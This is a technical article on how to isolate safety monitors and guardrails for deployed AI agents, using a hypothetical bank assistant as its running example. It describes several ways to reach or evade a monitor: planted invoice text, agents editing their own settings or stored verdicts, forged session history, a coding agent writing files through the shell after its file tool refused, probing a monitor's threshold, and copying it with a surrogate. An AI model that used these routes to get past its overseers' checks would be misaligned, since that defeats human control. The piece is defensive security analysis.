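# Isolating a Safety Monitor: Security Design of Defences Inside Deployed Machine Learning Systems

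## What a safety monitor is and what isolating it means

A safety monitor is a component that checks what a deployed machine learning system receives, produces or does, and can block an item or pass it to a person. Engineers add one because they cannot guarantee that the system will behave well on every input. The system being checked, called the watched system, may be a single model or an agent, which is a model that calls software tools to act on someone's behalf. The monitor's name varies by field. "Guardrail" is the usual term in papers on language models, while *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists "safety kernel", "safety manager", "safety bag" and "emergency layer" as terms in use for autonomous machines.

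A monitor is itself software, and anyone who wants the watched system to do harm has a reason to attack the monitor first. An outsider can practise evading it if they can call it freely, or switch it off if they can change its settings. To prevent this, designers isolate the monitor by removing every connection to it except those it needs to read its data and report its verdict.

As a hypothetical example, a bank uses a language model assistant to answer customers and prepare their payments. The assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a day, of which 100 (1 in 10,000) are harmful and 999,900 are harmless. A harmful request might come from a thief using a stolen login, or include an invoice with hidden text that steers the assistant towards the wrong account. A monitor checks every payment before the bank sends it. Some requests lead to several payments and many lead to none, but to keep the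 arithmetic simple, we count one item for the monitor per request.

### Common kinds of monitor

The most familiar kind of safety monitor is a classifier that reads a user's prompt or a language model's answer and estimates how likely it is to be harmful. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes the input version, which screens a prompt before the main model processes it. The user waits for both, so the classifier typically has less than 50 milliseconds. Such classifiers can wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a bank customer's question about what counts as money laundering. On 238 legitimate legal and compliance questions that contained high-risk words, one classifier with no training for the task wrongly flagged 85, and another flagged 215.

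Agents need a check on their actions after the model proposes a tool call and before the call runs. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) uses the example of an assistant much like the bank's, which sends email and transfers money under fixed policies. One policy caps what any recipient may receive in a day. Ordinary code can enforce that exactly by keeping a running total for each recipient. Another policy forbids emailing personal information to unapproved addresses. Ordinary code is not enough for this one, because whether a text contains personal information depends on its meaning, which only a fallible classifier can judge. Some action monitors judge a command by its effects rather than its wording. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at Google DeepMind and elsewhere, that runs each proposed command in a disposable layer over the file system,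 records what the command does, and keeps the changes only if the policy permits them. It also tracks where sensitive data has gone. The system lets an agent upload a harmless report, but refuses the same upload command once the agent has copied a confidential file into that report.

For perception and prediction models, which turn sensor data into an estimate, the monitor is often a plausibility check. A neural network can be wrong with high confidence, as Ferreira and colleagues point out, so engineers cannot use its raw confidence to detect its failures. The check needs other information, and *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) uses physics. It monitors a model that predicts how many operating cycles a machine has left before it fails. That number never rises, and it falls by at most one per cycle. If the prediction for a worn engine jumps from 40 cycles to 90,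 the model or the sensor data must be wrong, and the monitor sends the case to a human planner.

### From a score to a verdict

Most learned monitors first compute a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance of harm, and then compare it with a threshold. In Ray's formal version, the monitor flags an item x when its score s(x) is at least the threshold θ. Two error rates follow:

- false-block rate: α(θ) = P(s(x) ≥ θ, given that x is harmless)
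- miss rate: β(θ) = P(s(x) < θ, given that x is harmful)

A false block is a harmless item that the monitor blocks, and a miss is a harmful item that it allows. Raising the threshold reduces false blocks but increases misses. Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that for each miss rate there is a lowest false-block rate that any rule using the same information can achieve. Improving on that limit requires more information, but an attacker may be able to write to any extra data source the monitor uses.

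Getting a usable score can take some work. Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail from Meta, is a language model that answers "safe" or "unsafe", so *TWGuard* (2026) recovers a score from the probability the model gave to that first word. Scores can also cluster at the extremes, which leaves almost no room to move a threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that 99.8% of the scores from a guardrail that reasons in text before it answers were at zero or one. When the false-block rate had to stay at 1%, the guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches.

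The verdict is the monitor's decision on one item: allow, block or escalate to a person. For example, *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a monitor for prompts in Bangla that blocks a prompt when the estimated probability of harm reaches 0.43. Otherwise, it sends the prompt for review when its uncertainty, defined as one minus the probability of the likeliest label, reaches 0.45. It allows everything else. The argument for a middle verdict is that the evidence is often incomplete. *Kairos* (2026) argues that a monitor which can only allow or block an agent's action must decide at once, from a partial picture of where the data came from and what the user intended, so it will err towards blocking legitimate work or allowing attacks.

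But people have limited time for reviews, and when harmful requests are rare, they can spend most of it on harmless ones. Suppose the bank's monitor catches 90 of the day's 100 harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones. It then makes 90 correct blocks and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 blocked requests are harmful. Cutting the false-block rate to 0.1% raises this to about 1 in 12. For half of all blocks to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Small improvements are useful at this scale. In a test of email screening where 2% of messages were harmful, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, removed 25 false-positive reviews per 10,000 emails just by setting the threshold more carefully. At the bank's volume, a similar gain would save about 2,500 reviews a day.

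### Anderson's three requirements

The standard for a check that an attacker cannot get around comes from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972). The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and had to assume that a legitimate user might be hostile. The study proposed a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. The mechanism must always be invoked, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" whose completeness can be assured. The third requirement is usually called verifiability. Designers of agent monitors have adopted all three requirements, but each is harder to meet with a learned monitor than with a file-permission check.

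**Always invoked.** The monitor must cover every path from the model to an effect in the world. *Kairos* puts its monitor where the host machine handles input and output, so that every event in either direction passes through it. Checks inside individual tools leave gaps, as Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Ring-0 by Default* when they tested three coding agents. In the most permissive mode of Google's Gemini CLI, the file tool still refused to write a file outside the working folder. But in all five runs with a real model, the agent wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The bank would have the same gap if its monitor checked payments but not the standing orders that the assistant could also set up. Anderson held that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security apparatus and must itself be tamper-proof and verifiable.

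A monitor must be **tamper-proof**. For a conventional program, this mostly means protecting its code. A learned monitor also has weights, thresholds, rules and the data that engineers used to set them, and a change to any of these can alter its verdicts. Safety rules in the watched model's own prompt fail this requirement because they share an input with the untrusted text they are supposed to control, and that text can override them. Li and colleagues conclude that such rules meet none of the three requirements. A separate monitor can also be open to tampering. In the same tests, the model that reviews actions for OpenAI's Codex CLI had its verdict stored in a file that the agent could write to.

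The requirement that a monitor be **verifiable** is hard for a neural network to meet. Anderson judged one operating system of the day, with 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too large to analyse completely. A mid-sized language model such as Llama-3.1-8B has about 8 billion learned parameters. Parameters are not instructions, and the code that runs them is fairly short, but an auditor can learn very little from reading that code about which inputs the model will flag. Nobody has a formal specification of "harmful" either, so the auditor has nothing precise to verify the model against.

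Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to get round this. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, using BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and fed them 10,000 toxic examples. They then drew boxes around the resulting internal representations and calculated whether the worst point in each box would still score above the threshold. All three classifiers failed, in every arrangement of boxes. This result is weaker than a working attack, because a box drawn around real examples also includes points that perhaps no actual sentence reaches, the method cannot turn a failing point back into text, and it examines only the classifier's last step. But it does show that good test scores were not a guarantee. Anderson had made the same complaint about the "tiger teams" that tried to break into Air Force computers, arguing that when a team fails, the security of the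 system is still unknown.

One option is to use a monitor simple enough to prove things about. Sistla and colleagues write their policies in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. On two benchmarks for coding agents, their system blocked every attack within its scope, with false-block rates of 2.3% and 5.0%. That scope excludes attacks that depend purely on meaning and break no rule about data flow. Simplicity can have further drawbacks. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) acknowledges that its monitor is verifiable only because it matches the surface form of commands, a check that an adversary can evade, and that it is only partly tamper-proof. The other option is to keep the neural network and verify what surrounds it, checking that the network runs on every item, that the comparison with the threshold is correct, and that blocked items are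 actually stopped. The bank would probably want both, with a daily cap in provable code and a classifier for suspicious invoices.

### What the bank must trust, and what an attacker may know

The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the monitor's guarantees to hold. "Trusted" means that the guarantees depend on these parts, whether or not they deserve trust. For Sistla and colleagues, the list includes the operating system's kernel, the layer that records system calls, the file-system driver, the network proxy, and Lean with its compiler. Arunkumar and colleagues have to include the prediction model and the data that set their thresholds. They keep the monitor and its configuration outside the agent's container, the walled-off environment in which it runs. The bank's list would include the monitor's code, weights and thresholds, the machine it runs on, and the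 accounts of every employee who can change any of them. A shorter list leaves less to check and less to attack, and enclaves, which are hardware-protected areas of a machine, can remove much of the operating system from the list.

Keeping a monitor's design secret is a poor substitute for isolating it. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the machinery. The modern form, Kerckhoffs's principle, holds that a design should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public. Sistla and colleagues likewise assume an opponent who has read the entire policy but cannot alter or bypass the monitor. For the same reason, careful testers give their test attackers the full design. The principle fits learned monitors imperfectly, though. The owner of a cipher can quickly replace a leaked key, but a classifier's closest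 equivalent to a key is its weights, which take time and money to retrain. Outsiders can also learn a little about those weights from every verdict they see.

### An interface, a design and a decision

Claims that a monitor is "isolated" or "out of reach" tend to run together three different properties.

One property is an interface that nobody outside the system can call. The bank can have this because its monitor needs no public address, and can accept items only from the payment service and return verdicts only to it. Isolation provides this property if the designers have found every route to the interface.

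Keeping the monitor's design secret is harder. Isolation helps because it stops outsiders from downloading the weights or reading the thresholds on a settings page. But they may still learn about the design from former employees, from other banks that bought the same monitor, or by noticing which of their payments fail. The bank can benefit from secrecy while it lasts, but its safety should not depend on it.

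Even a fully isolated monitor can be influenced from outside through the data it reads. To judge a payment, it has to read the payee's name, the reference line and perhaps the invoice, and an attacker may have written all of them. Both of the model-based monitors that Li and colleagues examined run separately from the agent but receive the text of the agent's action under review, and the one in Codex CLI also receives tool output and the agent's own justification. Arunkumar and colleagues measured how much influence remains when an attacker cannot touch the monitor but knows its thresholds and can slightly distort the sensor readings. On healthy engines, the monitor cut the reach of an attacker who stays undetected from 0.529 to 0.046. The remaining reach came through the sensor data, which the monitor needs.

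## Listing the ways an attacker can reach the monitor

Designers can only remove the connections they know about, so they start isolating a monitor by listing every route through which someone could change a verdict or learn from one. For each route, they note who can read from it and who can write to it, then decide whether they can close it.

Existing lists of attacks on machine learning cover some of the ways an attacker can reach a monitor. A taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST (2025) names six capabilities an attacker might have: control over the training data, its labels, the model's parameters, the source code, or the inputs the model sees in use, and query access, which means sending inputs and seeing the predictions. All six matter for a learned monitor. But NIST leaves attacks on the platform underneath a model to conventional cybersecurity, and an attacker who can stop the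 monitor's process needs none of the six. A list of the ways to reach a monitor therefore needs four headings: the data it reads, the responses that reveal its verdicts, the interfaces for managing it, and the host it shares with other software.

### The four routes

The data route is the hardest to close because the monitor needs data to make judgments. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents inside other applications, lists user prompts, documents, web pages, tool responses, plugins, code repositories and other agents among the possible sources of hostile text. Old inputs can also affect new verdicts. The engine monitor that Arunkumar and colleagues built compares each new prediction with the median of earlier ones it accepted for the same machine. It does not store detected attacks, and using the median limits the effect of a single bad entry. Training data and the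 examples that engineers use to set thresholds also affect later verdicts, so they belong on the list.

Designers can narrow this route by giving the monitor less to read. The part of the engine monitor that checks predictions reads only sensor data, so text planted in a maintenance manual cannot affect it. The choice is less simple for the coding agent Claude Code, as described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, a language model replaces the person who would otherwise approve the agent's riskier actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, new sessions on several individual and team plans have started in this mode since 14 August 2026.

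The auto mode monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot argue for its action. It also removes tool outputs, because planted text usually enters there. Without them, the monitor lacks context. If an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the monitor cannot determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. Anthropic also tried showing the monitor only tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

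Responses include anything that lets an attacker work out a verdict, such as a score, a stated reason, or a payment that never arrives. When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, a person takes over, or the session ends if nobody is there. Replying lets the agent keep working after a mistaken block. In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real tool calls, the monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. If such errors were independent, a task with 200 checked actions would have about a 55% chance of at least one false block, so long tasks would be hard to finish if every block ended the session. The stated reason helps an honest agent recover, but it also helps anyone who has taken control of the agent.

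A management interface is any means of changing the monitor's code, weights, thresholds, rules or logs. Many of these are features that customers want. Auto mode's users can tell the monitor which domains and storage to trust, which kinds of action to block, and which exceptions to make. They can also set rules that let some commands skip the monitor. Anthropic switches off the broadest of these rules when auto mode starts, because they would let the most dangerous commands through unchecked. It concedes that its list of rules to switch off will always be incomplete.

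An interface can be open to some people but not others. Hightower reports, in a newsletter on agent engineering, that users and administrators can turn on Claude Code's auto mode through a setting, but Claude Code ignores that setting when it comes from a file inside a code repository. Someone who publishes a repository therefore cannot use its settings file to turn on auto mode for the people who download it.

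The host is everything the monitor shares with other software on its machine or network. Another process with the same privileges may be able to stop the monitor or read its memory. Anyone who can write to the monitor's files can replace its thresholds. The payment service relies on credentials to recognise a genuine verdict, so a thief with the monitor's key could send a forged "allow". The network determines which other machines can connect to the monitor.

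The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written by six cyber agencies from five countries, identifies credentials as a particular concern. Organisations often keep agents' secret keys unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents, or protect them poorly. An attacker who steals a key can act under a trusted identity, and the resulting logs look legitimate.

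### Five kinds of attacker

A route can be harmless or serious depending on who uses it, so the inventory also needs to list the possible attackers. An outside user works through the product's normal interface. The author of a document may never use the product, and only needs the system to read something they wrote. A compromised application or agent is software inside the system that now acts for an attacker. An insider works for the organisation, and a supplier provides a model, a library, a tool or the machine itself.

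| Attacker | Data | Responses | Management interfaces | Shared host | What isolation removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside user | Writes requests | Sees refusals and failed actions | Only if someone exposed one by mistake | None, unless the product runs on the user's machine | Direct calls to the monitor, scores and reasons, exposed settings |
| Author of a document | Writes text that the monitor may read | Sometimes sees an outcome, such as money arriving | Only by steering an agent that has access | Only by steering an agent that has access | The path from planted text to the settings and files |
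| Compromised application or agent | Writes much of what the monitor reads | Often receives verdicts directly | If its account can change settings | If it runs on the same machine | Shared accounts, files, credentials and memory |
| Insider | Can submit items like any user | May read the logs | Through their job | If they administer the machine | Access for staff who do not need it |
| Supplier | May provide training data | May receive logs | Through updates | If it runs the machine | Permanent access, though the supplied code remains |

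Attackers can also combine routes or use someone else's access. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical example of an insider with no administrator rights who asks an agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does. Security engineers call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. An inventory that recorded only the insider's own permissions would miss this route, so the designers also have to trace what each person can cause the agent to do.

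Suppliers raise a similar problem. In another of the agencies' scenarios, a company adds a third-party scheduling component to its customer support agent, and an attacker compromises the component. The agent keeps using permission decisions it saved earlier, which gives the attacker access to customer accounts and then to the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. A monitor would have the same weakness if other software could save and reuse its "allow" verdicts. The company that hosts the model also belongs on the list. *Kairos* assumes that the provider of the agent's model does not collude with the attacker, and notes that its users could drop this assumption by running the model themselves.

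One person can also hold two roles. *Kairos* distinguishes the principal, who gives the agent its task, from the operator, who writes the monitor's policy. On a developer's laptop these are usually the same person, so the user can reasonably control the monitor's settings. At the bank, customers give the assistant its tasks, but they should not be able to change what the monitor blocks.

### What coding agents can write to

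*Ring-0 by Default* provides the best evidence on how many of these routes current products leave open. Its title refers to the most privileged level of a processor, where the core of an operating system runs. Li and colleagues argue that a coding agent now does an operating system's work, since it manages files, starts processes, uses the network and loads other people's extensions. They searched agent products for a counterpart to each of 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks.

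Of the 116 mechanisms, only 11 had carried over intact, and 65 (56%) were missing. Another 26 existed, but their protection depended on the model's good behaviour or on a check that did not cover every path. The remaining 14 worked differently. For example, an operating system keeps a log that the programs it records cannot alter, whereas a coding agent writes its own log. Only four of the 11 intact mechanisms were protections, and all four were at the boundary between the agent and its host. This suggests that a monitor built into the agent's own software can rely on very little around it. The counts depend partly on judgment, because the researchers classified 84 of the mechanisms by analysing designs and documentation, and "missing" means that they found no counterpart.

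They then ran thirteen experiments on the coding agents Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The experiments covered 25 mechanisms, mostly ones where it was unclear from the documentation whether code or only a written instruction enforced a limit. In some runs, a script replaced the model to test what the software would permit regardless of the model's behaviour. In others, a real model chose its own actions, usually in five runs per case. The results matched the earlier analysis for 16 mechanisms, made it more precise for seven, and changed the verdict from "missing" to "present but weakly protected" for two.

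Several results bear directly on the routes to a monitor:

- **Settings.** In the most permissive mode, all three agents could write to their own settings files. Gemini CLI could also do so in the mode that lets an agent edit files. The study did not show that any product adopted the changes.
- **Stored verdicts.** The agent could write to the file that held Codex CLI's verdicts, but the researchers did not test whether altering it would release a blocked action.
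- **Credentials.** Under all three products, one process could read secrets, such as access keys, that another process of the same user held in its environment variables.
- **Network.** Limits on which machines an agent could contact applied to particular tools and not to the whole agent, so all three could reach a machine on the internal network.
- **History.** Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own session records in the most permissive mode. All three products accepted a forged entry in a saved session as a message from the user.

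The result on settings matters even though a user who picks the most permissive mode has chosen to go without most checks. These products load their configuration at the start of every session, so a change made in a permissive session might weaken a stricter one later. *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (2026), a mathematical study of prompt injection (instructions planted in content that a model reads), proves that a defence for one such agent holds if the agent can neither write the settings nor run a command without approval, so the proof does not apply when the agent can write the settings.

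The result on history is a problem for any monitor that works from records. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) describes a monitor that reads a log of agents' actions and blocks suspicious ones before they run. The design assumes that attackers cannot delete or change recorded events or falsify where they came from. That assumption is reasonable here because the log is kept in a separate environment, but it would fail for a monitor that relied on a coding agent's own session record. Even a monitor that reads only the user's messages would need a way to verify that the user wrote them. Anthropic encountered a milder version of this problem when one agent handed work to another. The first agent's instructions look like the user's inside the second agent, so Anthropic checks the task at handover, while the monitor can still determine who chose it.

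Li and colleagues also tested how two model-based monitors fail, but they did not look for text that would get a harmful action approved. Both monitors read text the agent writes, so an attacker could put such text there, but the tests do not measure how often this would succeed. Because such text might exist, *Kairos* leaves its own language-model judge out of the trusted computing base and lets the judge decide only cases that the written policy leaves open.

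The study was also limited to three products at fixed versions, with a single model and no person at the keyboard. With five runs per case, a result that occurs every time is still compatible with a true rate of about 57%. The products are designed for a developer's own machine, where the agent and its monitor naturally end up side by side. The bank runs its assistant on servers and can separate the two, but it has to check that they are actually separate.

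### The bank's inventory

The bank can now examine its own assistant route by route. In the table below, "closed" means nobody outside the trusted computing base can use the route. "Narrowed" means the route still exists but carries less information or is open to fewer people, and "unavoidable" means closing it would stop the monitor or the bank from doing its job.

| Route | Who could use it | What the bank does | Status |
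|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls to the monitor | Outside user | Accepts items only from the payment service | Closed |
| The assistant's access to settings and thresholds | Compromised agent, or anyone steering it | Gives the assistant no account on the monitor | Closed |
| Files, memory and credentials shared with the assistant | Compromised agent, or anyone steering it | Runs the monitor separately | Closed |
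| The assistant's explanation of a payment | Compromised agent | Leaves it out of what the monitor reads | Closed |
| The assistant's record of what the customer asked | Compromised agent | Takes the request directly from the banking app | Closed |
| Scores and reasons | Outside user, compromised agent | Keeps scores internal and gives only general reasons | Narrowed |
| Account history | Outside user, over time | Uses the bank's own ledger | Narrowed |
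| Staff accounts that can change the monitor | Insider | Limits their number and records each change | Narrowed |
| New versions of the model and its libraries | Supplier | Tests them before installing them | Narrowed |
| Control of the machine | Insider, supplier | Restricts administrator access | Narrowed |
| The customer's request, the payment details and the invoice | Outside user, document author, compromised agent | Reads only the parts it needs | Unavoidable |
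| Whether the payment goes through | Outside user, document author | Cannot hide it | Unavoidable |

A single configuration change, such as a new firewall rule or a shared password that an engineer sets up to save time, could reopen any of the first three routes, so the bank should repeat the inventory whenever the system changes. The bank cannot close the routes that insiders and suppliers use, because somebody has to be able to repair and update the monitor.

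Leaving out the assistant's explanation is a judgment call, but the bank is better off doing so because an assistant misled by a hidden instruction will probably give a misleading explanation. When Anthropic let its monitor read the agent's messages and tool outputs, the monitor did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. This is weak evidence for a bank, since the test set held only 52 dangerous actions from coding sessions. The drawback of leaving the explanation out is that a truthful one could keep a legitimate payment from being wrongly blocked.

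The customer's request, the payment details and the invoice will always reach the monitor, and a harmful payment can look ordinary. In an example from *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, an agent's plan contains a single payment, but planted text leads the agent to pay twice, first the attacker and then the real bill, and the monitor allows both requests. The bank's monitor could catch the extra payment if it also received the number of payments the customer requested. Whoever wrote the invoice cannot change that number, because the bank takes the request directly from its app. A thief logged in as the customer can change it, then watch the account to see whether the money leaves.

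## Limiting what the monitor's answers reveal

An attacker who cannot see inside a monitor can still learn how it behaves by sending it items and watching what happens to them. Attackers use this technique, called probing, to find the boundary of what the monitor permits, so that a harmful item can stay just within it. With enough answers, an attacker can also build a surrogate, an imitation of the monitor that they can study on their own computer, out of the owner's sight.

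Probing is much easier when outsiders can call the monitor directly. Suppose the bank had left its monitor at a public address. An attacker could send it thousands of invented payments an hour without moving money or risking a customer account, and every answer would come from the monitor alone. Through the banking app, each test needs a login and a payment that might really go through. A failed payment is also ambiguous, because the cause could be the assistant, the payment service or an empty account rather than the monitor. Closing the direct route therefore makes each answer harder to get and to interpret, but it doesn't hide the answers completely, because customers can still see what the bank does with each payment.

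### Four levels of exposure

How much an attacker learns depends on the form of the monitor's answers. Information theory measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

| Level of exposure | What the attacker gets | Most that one query can reveal | What the owner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable copy | The weights, and as many tests as their computer can run | No useful limit | Nothing |
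| Returned score | A number for every item | About 10 bits, if the score has 1,000 possible values | Every query |
| Visible verdict | Allow or block | 1 bit | Every query |
| No distinguishable response | The same reply in both cases | 0 bits | Every query |

A downloadable copy of the monitor is the worst case because the attacker can use the weights to calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an item would lower the item's score. The owner also cannot take the copy back. Some operators may still publish a monitor, for instance so that outsiders can verify that it ran.

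Returning a score creates a milder version of the same problem. If an attacker rewords an invoice and the monitor still blocks it, the attacker can tell that the new wording was an improvement if the score fell from 0.95 to 0.80, but not from the verdict alone. Developers who buy a monitor often want the score so they can set a threshold to suit their own product. The bank has no such customers, and even its payment service needs only the verdict.

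Outsiders can still see a monitor's verdicts when its score is hidden. Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) found in *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-Engineering Attack* that they can approximate a commercial monitor's policy from the responses of the product that contains it.

A response that looks the same whether or not the monitor flags a request would hide the verdict, but few products can offer one. OpenAI tried something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model with strong hacking skills. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how monitors sent suspicious requests to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills, so users got an answer instead of a refusal. Some of those users were doing legitimate security work, and without a notice they could not tell why their answers had become worse. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user suspected that the company was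 also quietly testing different models on its customers. This is only one complaint, but it illustrates how a hidden verdict can make people distrust the whole product. OpenAI soon began notifying users when it had rerouted them, which made the verdict visible again.

### How much a verdict can reveal

Most systems end up with a visible verdict, and one bit is only the most that such a verdict can reveal. Let p be the chance that the monitor will block an item, given everything the attacker already knows. The verdict then reveals at most

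H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

If a block and an approval are equally likely, the monitor's verdict reveals 1 bit. If the attacker is already 99% sure the item will pass, the verdict reveals only 0.08 bits on average, because it usually confirms what they expected.

To pick out one of 1,000 equally likely possibilities, an attacker needs about 10 bits of information. That takes at least 10 queries if each answer reveals 1 bit, or at least 124 if each reveals 0.08 bits. The bank cannot choose p, since attackers decide what to send. They learn fastest from items close to the monitor's blocking threshold, but the monitor will block about half of those.

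The formula covers only the choice between allowing and blocking a payment, and anything else the attacker can observe adds to the information revealed. If customers can also see when a payment has gone to a person for review, there are three possible outcomes, and each answer can reveal up to about 1.6 bits. Giving reasons for decisions and letting customers observe response times raise this limit further.

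### What a limit on blocked requests buys

The bank can penalise an attacker for blocked queries. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of research on evading machine learning systems, argues that many studies wrongly treat a blocked query as having no worse consequences for the attacker than an allowed one. In practice, a block can lead to rate limiting, block-listing or human review. Some newer attacks need only a few hundred blocked queries, but the critique points out that even that is more than enough to alert the defenders.

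A limit on blocks can help protect a monitor's secret threshold. Suppose the monitor blocks payments to new payees at or above a secret amount, and the attacker knows only that it is one of 1,000 values. With no limit on blocks, the attacker can halve the range with each test payment and needs at least 10 payments to be sure of finding the amount, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Now suppose the bank closes an account at its k-th block. After q queries, the number of different sequences of verdicts the attacker could have seen is at most

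C(q,0) + C(q,1) + … + C(q,k),

where C(q,i) is the number of ways to place i blocks among q queries. Each of the 1,000 amounts has to produce its own sequence, since otherwise the attacker could not tell two of them apart. The search therefore needs the smallest q for which this sum reaches 1,000. That is 19 queries if the bank allows three blocks, 45 if it allows two, and 999 if it allows one. The last figure is so high because the first block ends the search, so the attacker can only creep up from the permitted side, one value at a time.

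*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) uses the same count for a different problem. Analysts who keep testing ideas on the same held-back data can fit their conclusions to its quirks. The paper proposes a safeguard that answers yes-or-no questions about the data but stops after a fixed number of failures. It can safely answer many questions as long as few fail, because a long run of passes reveals little.

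Only a strict limit helps. Claude Code's auto mode allows 20 blocks in total, which would not slow this search because it never takes more than 10. That limit is still useful for stopping a stuck agent.

The example also varies only one feature of a request, whereas real invoices can differ in many ways, which makes the monitor's behaviour much harder to map fully. But a thief needs only one harmful payment to pass. The bank's monitor misses 10 of every 100 harmful requests, so if the misses are independent, a thief who tries three different ones has about a 27% chance of getting at least one through. Limiting what the answers reveal can't make up for a monitor that misses too many harmful requests.

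Extra accounts weaken the limit quickly. If the bank closes each account at its first block, an attacker with one account needs 999 queries, but one with three accounts can be blocked three times and needs only 19. With ten accounts, the limit has no effect. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) indicates how many accounts a determined group can obtain. The company accused three AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, an average of fewer than 700 per account. One reselling service ran over 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned. These groups wanted to copy the model rather than its monitors, but they would also have defeated a per-account limit. A bank is better protected than most online services because it verifies identity before it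 opens an account, but an attacker can get around this check by stealing the logins of existing customers.

A strict limit also harms honest customers, so a monitor has to be accurate before its owner can reasonably adopt one. Suppose a customer makes 100 payments a year and the monitor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless payments. If the errors are independent, the customer has a 63% chance of at least one false block in the year and about an 8% chance of at least three. Even the looser limit would therefore close the accounts of about 1 in 12 honest customers every year. If the bank cut the false-block rate to 0.1%, the chance of three or more would fall to about 1 in 6,700. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, since a customer with unusual habits will probably trigger the monitor repeatedly, so some customers would fare much worse than these averages.

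### What hiding the answers cannot stop

An attacker can sometimes get a surrogate without querying the monitor. If the bank built its monitor on a public model such as Llama Guard, the attacker could download that model and look for payments it fails to flag. Some of those payments would probably also get past the bank's version, even after the bank had trained it further. Buying a monitor from a supplier that sells it widely creates a similar risk, because an attacker might be able to buy it too.

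*Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) recommends keeping the models that filter a live system strictly separate from publicly available ones. But when the same researchers, at the safety organisation FAR.AI, compared monitors that anybody can download, the best performer was Gemma 2, a general-purpose model from Google, with a prompt they had written themselves. It beat models that companies had built specifically as monitors. A bank that rules out public models may therefore have to give up its strongest option or pay to train a replacement. If it used a public model with a secret prompt, an attacker would already have every part of the monitor except the prompt.

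Attackers can also infer a verdict from whether the action happened. For example, an attacker who sends an invoice can check their bank account to see whether it was paid, without seeing any message from the monitor. Rewording those messages can't hide the verdict.

The bank can at least slow this down by delaying the outcome. If it released all payments to new payees the next morning, a search of 10 steps would take 10 days, and one of 999 steps would take nearly three years. The delay has to apply to allowed payments as well, or a fast payment would reveal that the monitor had allowed it. The delay would annoy customers who need to pay a plumber today, and an attacker with several accounts could still run many tests in the same night. But it would also give staff time to review doubtful payments, which may be the better reason to have it.

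### What to tell an honest user

As with auto mode, the reason a monitor gives for a block can help both an honest agent and an attacker who reads the agent's messages. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) compared silent refusals, explanations, and messages whose style the monitor had learned by practising against an attacker.

Their main example would apply to the bank. A customer asks an agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent by €100, but it also contains planted text giving a new account for the money. The agent proposes a payment with the correct amount but the wrong account, and the monitor rejects it.

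A silent monitor returns a fixed sentence saying that it cannot complete the request. The attacker learns only that the attempt failed, but the agent gives up and the rent stays at the old amount. An explanatory monitor might return the rule it applied, that a new recipient must appear in at least two transaction records. The agent can then look for a second record, but the attacker also learns what to forge. The learned message includes the amount and recipient of the previous payment and a reminder that the customer asked to change only the amount, which the agent can use to correct its proposal. The attacker gains very little, because nothing they plant in a document can change what the customer asked for.

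The method depends on the monitor receiving the customer's authenticated request by a protected path, because the attacker can rewrite almost everything else the agent reads. The researchers also set fixed rules for the monitor's messages. Each message must name a problem that somebody can check from outside, must not reveal how the monitor detected it, and must not suggest a remedy that an attacker could satisfy just by making a claim.

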